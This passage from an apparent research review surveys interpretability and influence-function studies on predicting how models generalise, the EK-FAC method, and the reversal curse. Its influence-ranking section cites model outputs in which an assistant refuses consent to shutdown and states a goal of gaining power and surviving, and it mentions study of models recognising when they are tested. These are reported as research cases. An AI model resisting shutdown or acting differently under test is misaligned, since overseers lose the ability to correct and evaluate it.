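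The forecasts also depend on the model's activity on the altered prompt, and counterfactual simulation is run only after the model has answered. For individual answers, the forecasts are therefore closer to detection, applied to errors instead of misconduct, and are not input predictions. The more general claim, that answers will tend to be wrong where the variable breaks down, came from ordinary prompts and applied to altered ones. It is confirmed for these tasks, most convincingly for the names and cities.

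There is less evidence for other models. On unaltered questions about cities, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, while confidence scored 0.649. Huang and colleagues didn't run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much compute.

### Predicting which rule a network learned

Li and colleagues came closer to a true input prediction in their bracket experiments. They examined each network's attention only on familiar strings, then predicted how that network would treat new ones.

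Both rules can be stated using a running total that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. The counting rule requires the total to end at zero, and the nesting rule also requires that it never falls below zero.

| String | Running total | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training and familiar tests |
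| `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Training and familiar tests |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | True | False | New tests only |

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers. They varied the number of attention heads, the random starting weights, the order of the data, and the weight decay, which discourages large weights. Every transformer got at least 99% of familiar strings right.

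On the new strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time. Only three followed the nesting rule every time, although 28 did so on at least 90% of strings. Another 18 followed neither rule and answered true whenever the first bracket was an opening one. Someone who knew only the two intended rules would not have predicted this shortcut. It would get half of the false training strings wrong, so these networks must have been doing something else on familiar data.

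Li and colleagues looked at how each head distributed its attention at the end of a string to predict the rule. They called a position a violation if the running total there was below zero, as it is at the last two brackets of `(())))`. They classified a head as hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. But only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had such a head, so finding one was more useful for predicting a network's behaviour than not finding one.

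A simpler baseline, using only the network's depth, width and weight decay, was at first better at picking out the nesting networks, with an AUC-ROC of 0.95 compared with 0.85 for the heads. Li and colleagues then tested networks whose combination of depth and weight decay was missing from the data used to fit the baseline. The baseline fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the heads scored 0.73. This confirms the input prediction, and looking inside the network helped when nobody had seen how similar networks behaved.

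These predictions may not have required interpreting the heads as hierarchical. The researchers also trained a classifier on 15 general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position attended to, none of which involves nesting. It scored 0.88 in the first test and 0.75 in the second, slightly better than the heads both times.

### Moving the right verb to the front

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. A familiar example is "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both rules move "does" in this example.

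Moving the first auxiliary and moving the main auxiliary turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the second gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences but differed on sentences like this.

The researchers looked for heads that consistently attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. They made up 85% of all the models that mostly followed the rule, which implies that about 53 of the 79 did. Guessing that every model follows the rule would therefore be right 67% of the time, while predicting from the heads would be right about 72% of the time. The AUC-ROC was 0.76, so the heads did help predict which models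 would follow the rule, but the gain was fairly small.

### What happened when the researchers removed the patterns

If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a bracket network attend equally to all earlier tokens.

The result depended on how the heads behaved on the new strings. Some heads always attended to violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less often once the pattern was gone. Other heads attended to violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads followed the rule more often. The researchers found the same thing when they altered one head at a time.

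This reversal applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on new strings, whereas the predictions used heads classified by their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the second kind changed their behaviour between familiar and new strings. When they grouped the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, removing either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. The separation between prediction and cause is therefore less clear for the heads used in the predictions.

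The question-forming models are a cleaner example. The heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted the rule the models followed, even though the models didn't seem to depend on those heads. Removing them changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

Removing a part and testing the network on familiar inputs was also a poor way to predict the effect on new ones. In the bracket networks, removing a part reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on new strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. A researcher who removes a part and sees no change on familiar inputs could therefore badly underestimate its effect on new ones.

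### Whether causal structure predicts better

Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are the most reliable predictors, while Li and colleagues got useful predictions from features without a simple causal role. These results are compatible because the two groups predicted different things.

Huang and colleagues compared answers from a single model. If the model needs the position variable to choose a name, a garbled position should lead to a wrong answer. Activity that the model doesn't use could look normal whether or not the answer is right. Li and colleagues compared whole networks, where a head can be informative even if it is only a by-product of learning a rule, provided training usually produces the two together. The head may stop being informative in networks trained differently, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar settings could be a mild case of this.

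Across both groups' results, however, a causal role on familiar inputs was neither sufficient nor necessary for a feature to be a good predictor. Huang and colleagues found early-layer activity that passed the interchange tests but only weakly predicted errors on altered prompts, probably because the model computes it easily even when the final answer is wrong. The heads in the question-forming models predicted the rule even though they failed the removal test.

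*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should claim only what their evidence can support. Observations can show that an internal part and a behaviour occur together, and interventions can show the average effect of a change over a set of prompts. By this standard, Li and colleagues have good evidence that certain heads accompany certain rules, but less evidence about why. Knowing that they occur together is enough to choose among networks from the same population.

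Neither group used both approaches on the bracket networks. Doing so would compare them more directly, by showing whether a causal variable found on familiar strings predicts the rule better than the heads do.

### Attempts in larger models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 apply similar ideas to image classifiers. In one of them, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues measured how the internal activity for images of one class spreads out, rather than looking for a mechanism. They found in small networks that too much compression of this activity went with poor performance on new classes. They then applied the finding to published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

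Each type of network came with older and newer weights, and the newer ones were more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues forecast which set of weights would do better on nine other image collections once a simple classifier had been trained on its features. This is a training prediction because it involves further training. The forecasts were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%.

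This baseline is easy to beat because the older weights usually did better. According to the published results, always choosing them would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. Nobody would have known to do that beforehand, but one fact about the newer weights accounts for most of the success, and a single network type accounts for nearly all the rest. The measure also failed to carry over to blurred or otherwise corrupted images of familiar classes, where ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

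Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used circuits. They trained 48 classifiers on pictures in three styles, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on a fourth, such as sketches. For each classifier, they extracted a circuit for every class in every familiar style and calculated

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

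The first average compares circuits across styles, so a high score means that the classifier uses similar circuits to recognise a dog in a photograph and a dog in a cartoon, and a different circuit to recognise a horse. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the unseen style. The correlation was 0.73 when the ranking was based on accuracy on held-out pictures in the familiar styles.

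The input prediction held for these classifiers, though the practical gain may be modest. When cartoons were the unseen style, someone would have had to try the top five classifiers by circuit score to include the best one, or the top seven by ordinary accuracy. Training method explains part of the correlation, because classifiers trained in the standard way had low scores and low accuracy. But the score ranked different network designs well when the training method was the same. Banerjee and colleagues prove a link between circuits and accuracy only for a perfect classifier, and otherwise rely on the correlation they observed.

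The closest attempt in large language models is a competition, which *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents as continuing the work of Huang and Li. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it. They must predict whether the model will still be right after a specified kind of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The organisers can check the predictions by generating many variants of each problem and looking at the model's answers.

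Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, where chance accuracy was 50%. A probe of the model's internal activity reached 58%, and a classifier based on its uncertainty while reasoning reached 69%. Both figures varied considerably between parts of the data. The rules also let entrants use evidence from the model's outputs, so a good internal method may have to compete with altering the problem and asking the model again. No one has yet tested whether this prediction can be made from internal structure for the strongest entrants' models. The organisers plan to hold the competition's workshop on 11 December 2026, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website.

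## Whether larger models generalise more abstractly: the influence-function evidence

Influence functions, unlike circuits and attention heads, can be used to look for the training texts behind a model's behaviour. In August 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied them to models of four sizes and concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly. The texts behind a small model's answer tended to share words with it, while those behind a large model's answer tended to share its theme.

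If larger models generalise more abstractly, a training text should affect a larger model across a wider range of wordings, languages and situations than a smaller one. How well the published influence rankings support this depends on what an influence score estimates.

### Deriving the influence formula

Training looks for the weights, written θ, that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts a training example z. With n examples, the average loss is

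J(θ) = [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] / n

Suppose training puts a little extra emphasis ε on one example z, so that it minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead of J(θ). The best weights shift slightly, and the influence of z on the weights is the rate at which they shift as ε moves away from zero.

Calculating this rate requires the gradient ∇L(z, θ) and the Hessian H. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on z would rise if that weight increased. The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for each weight, giving how fast the gradient of J changes as the weights change. For a model with one weight, H is a single number, the curvature of the loss. The higher the curvature, the less a small change to the loss moves the best weight.

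The formula follows in four steps:

1. At the best weights, the gradient of J is zero. Otherwise a small step would reduce the loss.
2. Extra emphasis on z adds ε∇L(z, θ) to the gradient, so the old weights are no longer the best ones.
3. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ.
4. The gradient must be zero at the new best weights, so HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, which gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

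Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of H, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that removing an example is roughly the same as setting ε to −1/n, which cancels the example's share of the average.

Researchers usually care about a model's behaviour more than its weights. They choose a quantity f(θ), such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and combine its gradient with the shift in the weights:

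influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The raised T means that matching entries are multiplied and the products are added. A training text gets a high score if learning it would change the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-weight model that Grosse and colleagues studied, so a typical answer depended on a great many texts.

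### A worked example with three points

Suppose a model with one weight, y = θx, is trained on three examples, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the loss on each is half the squared error. The best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 23/14, or about 1.64.

To estimate the effect of removing the last point, we first need its gradient. The model predicts 4.93 at x = 3, which is 1.07 too low, so the gradient is −3 × 1.07 = −3.21. The curvature of each point's loss is x², so H is the average of 1, 4 and 9, or 4.67. The influence on θ is therefore 3.21/4.67 = 0.69. Multiplying by −1/3 gives an estimated change in θ of −0.23.

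The two remaining points lie exactly on the line y = x, so θ falls from 1.64 to 1, a change of −0.64. The estimate has the right sign but is only about a third of the right size.

The error comes from the third step of the derivation, which uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing a point also removes its share of the curvature, called its leverage. The last point has a leverage of 9/14, or 0.64. Without it, the remaining data constrain θ much less, so θ moves further than the formula implies. In this simple model, dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage corrects the error exactly: −0.23/0.36 = −0.64.

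The first point has a leverage of only 1/14. The formula estimates that removing it would raise θ by 0.046, and the actual rise is 0.049.

One document among billions usually has very little leverage, so this error may not matter much for a language model. It could matter for a page that is the only source of an obscure fact, or for a large group of documents removed together. The example is also unusually favourable to the formula because, unlike a language model, it has a single best weight and an exact value for the curvature.

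### Why large models need EK-FAC

Developers stop training a language model before it reaches the lowest possible loss, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, and the formula no longer works. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI, where G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is an approximation of the curvature that is never negative, and λI adds a small positive amount in every direction.

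With this replacement, the score approximates how the finished model would change if it learned a document slightly better, with penalties for moving its weights or altering its other outputs. Researchers call this the proximal Bregman response function. The score no longer approximates the result of retraining the model without the document.

The next obstacle is the size of G, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 810 million weights, G would have about 656 quadrillion entries. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the work of inverting such a table grows with the cube of the number of weights, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the work by eight.

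Grosse and colleagues got around this with EK-FAC, which stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It has three parts:

1. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer needs only its own, smaller table.
2. It approximates each layer's table by combining two much smaller ones. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together.
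3. It uses the two small tables to find a set of directions in which the weights can move, then measures the curvature along each direction from data.

For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full table would have 16 trillion entries. The two small tables have 17 million entries in total, and the third part adds 4 million measured curvatures.

An older method called LiSSA refines its estimate through repeated small corrections, often thousands of them, and has to start again for every question about the model. EK-FAC builds its tables once and reuses them. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, the two methods were about equally accurate, but EK-FAC was far faster when there were several questions.

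EK-FAC still requires a gradient for each training passage, and computing these for the whole training set would take as much compute as training the model. For most of their analysis, Grosse and colleagues instead scored an unfiltered sample of at least 10 million passages, each 512 tokens long, for dozens of questions at once. Scoring only the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the question would take less compute, but it would hide the abstract connections at issue here.

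### What the rankings looked like in 2023

The four models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. In the best-known example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For the smallest model, all 20 of the most influential passages shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or no connection to its meaning. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. Another was about an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing".

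For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's crew is about to abandon its computer, Hal. The second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, face to face with a snake. Both passages share few words with the exchange, but in each a character faces the end of its existence.

Other questions gave similar contrasts:

| What the assistant or model wrote | A top passage for the 810-million model | A top passage for the 52-billion model |
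|---|---|---|
| A refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | An argument about parody containing "a race to the bottom" | Advice on designing an AI agent's objectives |
| A solution to a sum about selling clips | A court case about clips on a lift | A calculation of people's average number of friends |
| Code for a search algorithm, with its variables renamed A, B, C and D | Text repeating A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |
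| A joke biography of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, whom the joke mentions | A satire about Brexit |
| A plan for making as many paperclips as possible | The word "paper" over and over | An article on the risks of very capable AI |
| A statement that its goal is to gain power and survive | Tips for hacking a Minecraft server | An essay on machines that resist being switched off |
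| "the Consumer Price Index", as a measure of inflation | An economics text naming the index | A quiz page naming the index |

The last row is an exception. At every model size, the top 100 passages for simple facts often contained the necessary information, and those for famous quotations contained near-copies. The claim about abstraction therefore applies mainly to answers that require more than recall.

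Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence carries across languages. For two questions, the one about shutdown and one about what water is made of, they found the ten most influential English passages for each model. Then they translated the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English passages again. The passages had almost no influence on the translated answers for the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size.

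This is better evidence than the individual passages because it compares numbers across all four model sizes. However, it covers only two questions, and a small model that had barely learned Korean or Turkish would probably give the same result, however abstractly it generalised in English.

### How far the examples support the claim

The passages in the table are examples and were not always the top-ranked ones. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues showed the second-ranked passage for the sum about clips, the third for the search algorithm and the fourth for the paperclips. They excluded passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether these passages are errors or real influences. If they are real, excluding them may have hidden some word matching in the large model.

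Paid readers summarised the top passages for seven questions and found most of them relevant. But nobody scored the passages for abstractness, so we can't tell from them how fast it rises with model size. The top passages also leave out much of the influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% supplied between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question.

The comparison may also partly measure how well each of the four models could already predict the assistant's replies, because a larger model with further training wrote them. The researchers then asked which passages would make each smaller model more likely to produce the same text. The 810-million-parameter model might never have written a reply about wanting to continue existing. If it gave that phrase a very low probability, any passage containing the phrase would make the reply more likely.

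As noted earlier, Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, and their scores covered only some of the weights and part of the training text. The 52-billion-parameter model was much smaller than the leading models even in 2023. They checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response described above, not against retraining. The check used small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, so it didn't measure accuracy at the sizes where the abstract passages appeared.

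Even in the largest model, a passage had much less influence if it gave the answer before the words of the question.

### What the claim would predict

Grosse and colleagues did not retrain any of their models, so their rankings explain outputs only after the fact, but their claim implies predictions about retraining. If developers removed all stories about survival from the training data but kept every passage with the words "continue existing", the large model should become noticeably less likely to object to shutdown, and the small model should hardly change. If they instead removed the passages with those words and kept the stories, the small model should change more than the large one.

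Larger models do better on most tests, so almost any measure of how well they apply what they have learned will rise with size. Such a rise is consistent with larger models generalising more abstractly, but it would probably occur even if they did not. These predictions therefore compare two kinds of text, and confirming them requires evidence that abstractly related text becomes more important relative to text that shares words as models grow.

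Most of the later evidence shows only agreement in direction, and some of it doesn't show even that.

### Procedures and facts in two Cohere models

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. For each model, the researchers ranked 5 million training documents by influence on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line and solving linear equations.

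Documents that scored high for one slope question tended to score high for others with different numbers. The same was true of most of the mathematical tasks but of few factual questions. This suggests that the documents taught a procedure. To check that the correlation didn't come from similar wording, the researchers repeated the analysis on questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

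The researchers also searched the top 500 documents for the answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and 0%. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did include documents containing the result of at least one step, but they ranked lower. The top documents for slope questions often gave the method instead, as a formula or code.

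This is good evidence that both models handled sums differently from facts, but the evidence about size is thinner. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Individual documents also mattered less for reasoning than for facts, and this contrast was stronger in the larger model, even on questions that both models answered. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as what year a particular library opened, so the fall from 55% to 30% may not reflect a move away from looking up facts.

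These results agree in direction with the 2023 claim. They don't show a change from matching words to using procedures, because the 7-billion-parameter model already used procedures. Both studies also used EK-FAC and included Juhan Bae as a researcher, so any systematic error in the method could affect both. The researchers retrained a model to check their scores, but only at the 7-billion size and only on fine-tuning data, so the check couldn't test the effect of size.

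They also acknowledge that their sample may have missed rare documents that the models rely on heavily for reasoning, but they think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant.

### Grammar in much smaller models

Two studies from late 2026 applied influence functions to grammar in small models and found mixed evidence on whether larger models generalise more abstractly. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, using a larger network for the larger datasets, and examined the ten most influential sentences for each grammatical test.

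One test involved reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". In models trained on less text, more of the most influential training sentences contained a reflexive pronoun. In models trained on more text, a larger share had only a related structure, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues consider this consistent with more abstract generalisation at larger scale. But the differences for the other three grammatical patterns were modest, and the researchers trained each model from only one random starting point.

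The smallest model had also barely learned the rule, so it is hard to tell how it generalises it. It chose the correct reflexive 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and leaving sentences with reflexives out of its training slightly improved its score. The amount of training text and the size of the network increased together, so the study can't separate their effects.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied models with about 67 million weights, a twelfth the size of the smallest model in the 2023 study. If small models mainly match words, these models should too. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers excluded the sentences that contained the pattern and examined the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences.

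These sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test items than random sentences of similar length and word frequency did (1.15 to 1.33 times as much). But they met some of the structural conditions for the pattern far more often, at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. Retraining without them also harmed the models' grammar more than retraining without the sentences that shared the most words with the test items.

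Very small models can therefore generalise from structure as well as from words. Dai and colleagues tested only one size of model, so their result doesn't refute the claim that abstraction increases with size. Shared words also have less chance to affect their scores, because each test compares a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one and most of the vocabulary cancels out. The score for the shutdown reply, by contrast, counted every word of the reply. Word matching in the 810-million-parameter model may therefore have depended partly on the kind of question.

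### Shared features and shared responses to data

Lindsey and colleagues used a different method, which wouldn't share the errors of EK-FAC. They recorded which features were active when a model read a paragraph and translations of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more features in common between languages than a smaller model did, and the shared proportion was more than twice as high according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

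This result fits the finding that English passages influence Korean and Turkish answers more in larger models. But it compares only two models, which may differ in more than size, and it is an observation of their internals. A model could represent "large" with the same feature in French and Chinese and still be unable to apply some of what it learns in one language to the other. Testing that would require training both models on new information in one language and asking them about it in another.

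In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on each of ten collections of text and measured their loss on six test sets. Their results seem at first to count against the claim. A collection that helped the small models on a test set generally helped the large ones too. Losses for models with 57 million weights closely tracked those for models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. The losses still tracked each other on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing.

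The agreement was weaker on two factual question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models, which had 40 million weights. But on the other four tests, the losses moved together too closely for data to have affected small and large models in completely different ways.

Both studies could still be right. The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained was smaller than the smallest in the 2023 study, so they could not have detected a change that appears only above that size. They also measured the effect of a whole collection of text, which doesn't show why the text helps. Science fiction, for example, might lower a small model's loss because it contains useful phrases and a large model's loss because of its themes.

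Their experiments on image classifiers came closer to comparing individual examples. The most helpful and most harmful training images were often the same for small and large networks. On ImageNet, scores from the largest network had a correlation of 0.21 with the real effect of changing its training images, and scores from networks a thousand times smaller had a correlation of 0.19 with that effect. Both correlations are weak, so the method may be too imprecise to detect a change in how the networks generalise.

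Khaddaj and colleagues confirm that small models can often be used to predict which dataset will suit a larger one. This is a different prediction from the claim that larger models generalise more abstractly, which their results neither confirm nor refute.

### Fine-tuning on descriptions

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It lets researchers control what a model learns and test how widely the model applies it, using a fraction of the compute that pretraining needs. Two studies from 2023 did this with models of different sizes.

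In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, one text said that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German, and another said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The question contained neither "Pangolin" nor "German", so a model had to combine the two texts to answer in German.

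The models failed when they saw each description in only one wording. With 300 paraphrases of each, they succeeded when the question named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company. Larger versions of both GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 did better on both kinds of question.

Berglund and colleagues actually changed the training data and then tested the models on new inputs, and the result fits the claim about abstraction. But their aim was to forecast when models might recognise that they are being tested, not to check the influence rankings. The larger models also improved on the easier questions that named the chatbot, so they may simply have learned more from the same texts. The result therefore again agrees with the claim only in direction.

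Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, took that result as a reason to expect larger models to rely more on general statements and less on examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on short profiles of teachers. In some versions, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women. The training texts also included statements about countries with no profiles, such as a claim that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. They tested how far such a statement would change the profiles a model wrote for that country.

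The statements had a small but consistent effect. The table shows this effect for four sizes of GPT-3 as the change in the natural log of the odds. If the model would otherwise describe 20% of a country's teachers as women, a change of 0.31 raises that share to about 25%, and a change of 0.52 raises it to about 30%.

| Version of the test | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
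| Original statements | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Statements avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Question names the capital city instead of the country | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Statements name cities, question names the country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The values in the first row rise only slightly for a model more than 400 times larger, and Meinke and Evans report no strong evidence for their hypothesis.

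The other rows are a more direct test of the 2023 claim, because they remove words that the statements and the test had in common. If small models depend on shared words, they should lose more of the effect than large ones. When the statements used words such as "men" and "women" instead of "male" and "female", the effect almost vanished in the smallest model, while the largest kept about two thirds of it. Asking about capital cities gave a similar contrast. But when the statements named only cities, the smallest model kept 58% of the effect and the largest kept 42%, the opposite of what was predicted.

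The pattern in the second row is also fragile. Meinke and Evans repeated the test with additional statements that correctly described countries in the profiles, which gave the models evidence that such statements were reliable. The effect without "male" and "female" was then 0.31 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest, so most of the difference between them disappeared. In the original test, Llama-2 kept 73% of its effect without those words at 7 billion weights, but only 37% at 13 billion.

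Of these experiments, these variations come closest to testing the claim, because they change the training data and vary how many words it shares with the question. Their results are mixed, but they were not designed to compare model sizes, and some of the figures come from only four training runs. The prediction that larger models draw relatively more on abstractly related pretraining text remains untested.

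## Influence claims tested by changing the training data

Researchers have tested other influence claims by changing the training data and retraining the model. The results agree most clearly with the influence claims on word order. Grosse and colleagues had found that word order affects a passage's influence. A month later, another group reported that models trained on facts in one order could not answer questions in the reverse order.

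### Facts stated in one order

Grosse and colleagues studied the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and found that the most influential passages for the answer "George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the man. To check whether order mattered, they wrote passages about invented subjects, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They then computed how much each passage would influence the model's completion of that sentence, without training the model on any of them.

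A reworded passage kept its high influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first lowered the influence every time. The influence that remained didn't change when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, so it came from the name alone. If the scores are right, a model that read "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" would learn nothing useful about who the first president was.

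Translation gave a similar result. For a prompt to translate English into Mandarin, most of the top passages had the English before the Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order cut the influence at least tenfold. In their printed example it fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English added little when it came second.

They suggest this happens because a model's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the next words. A sentence that starts with Pfaff's name therefore changes how the lower layers represent him, whereas answering the question requires the upper layers to produce his name. They also warn that full training might still teach a model to reverse a fact, because the scores are only local estimates.

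Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One group of 30 facts always gave the name first, and another 30 always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, to show the models that facts can be reversed. The researchers then asked the models about the first two groups in new wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

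| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model might have learned something about the reversed fact without learning enough to answer correctly. To check, the researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three at each of four model sizes. In 11 of them, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

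Larger datasets, other training settings and a different family of models didn't help. But when the researchers put a fact in the prompt instead of the training data, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly. So the models could do the reasoning, but training on a fact in one order didn't let them recall it in the other.

### Whether the influence result was a prediction

Berglund and colleagues seem to have discovered the effect independently of the influence study, which they call contemporary with their own. Two of them had come across the effect while working on *Taken out of context*, the earlier study of invented chatbots, and the two groups used different methods and models. However, Berglund and colleagues thank Roger Grosse for comments, so they knew about the influence results before they published.

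Neither group published a forecast before the experiment. Berglund and colleagues say that the influence results "would predict" a failure to reverse facts seen in one order during pretraining. They say their own experiment, which used fine-tuning instead, confirms a closely related prediction. They also report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch, which largely addresses the difference between fine-tuning and pretraining.

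By this report's standards, the word-order claim is confirmed as a claim about training, although by independent findings that agree, not by a registered prediction. This is still strong evidence, because most people would have expected a model to manage such a simple reversal, and the influence scores could have been wrong for the reason Grosse and colleagues gave. The experiment showed that full fine-tuning had the same limitation as the local estimate.

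### Reversed facts in later models

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in GPT-4's training data, or which name came first.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, since many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

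The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. The word-order finding therefore applies to a common way of training and may not hold for models trained differently.

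The leading models of 2026 appear to be untested on controlled reversals. A proper test would need new invented facts and access to fine-tuning. Questions about celebrities wouldn't be enough, because the models' training data may include the facts in both orders, and a model that searches the web or writes out its reasoning could add the missing fact to its context before answering.

### Looking for the sentences that taught a pattern

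Most influence rankings make a more specific claim than the word-order result, namely that these particular texts taught the model this behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the rankings find the right texts. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They separated out every training sentence they could find that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact.
2. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another without those sentences. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had probably taught those.
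3. They ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence on each item, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

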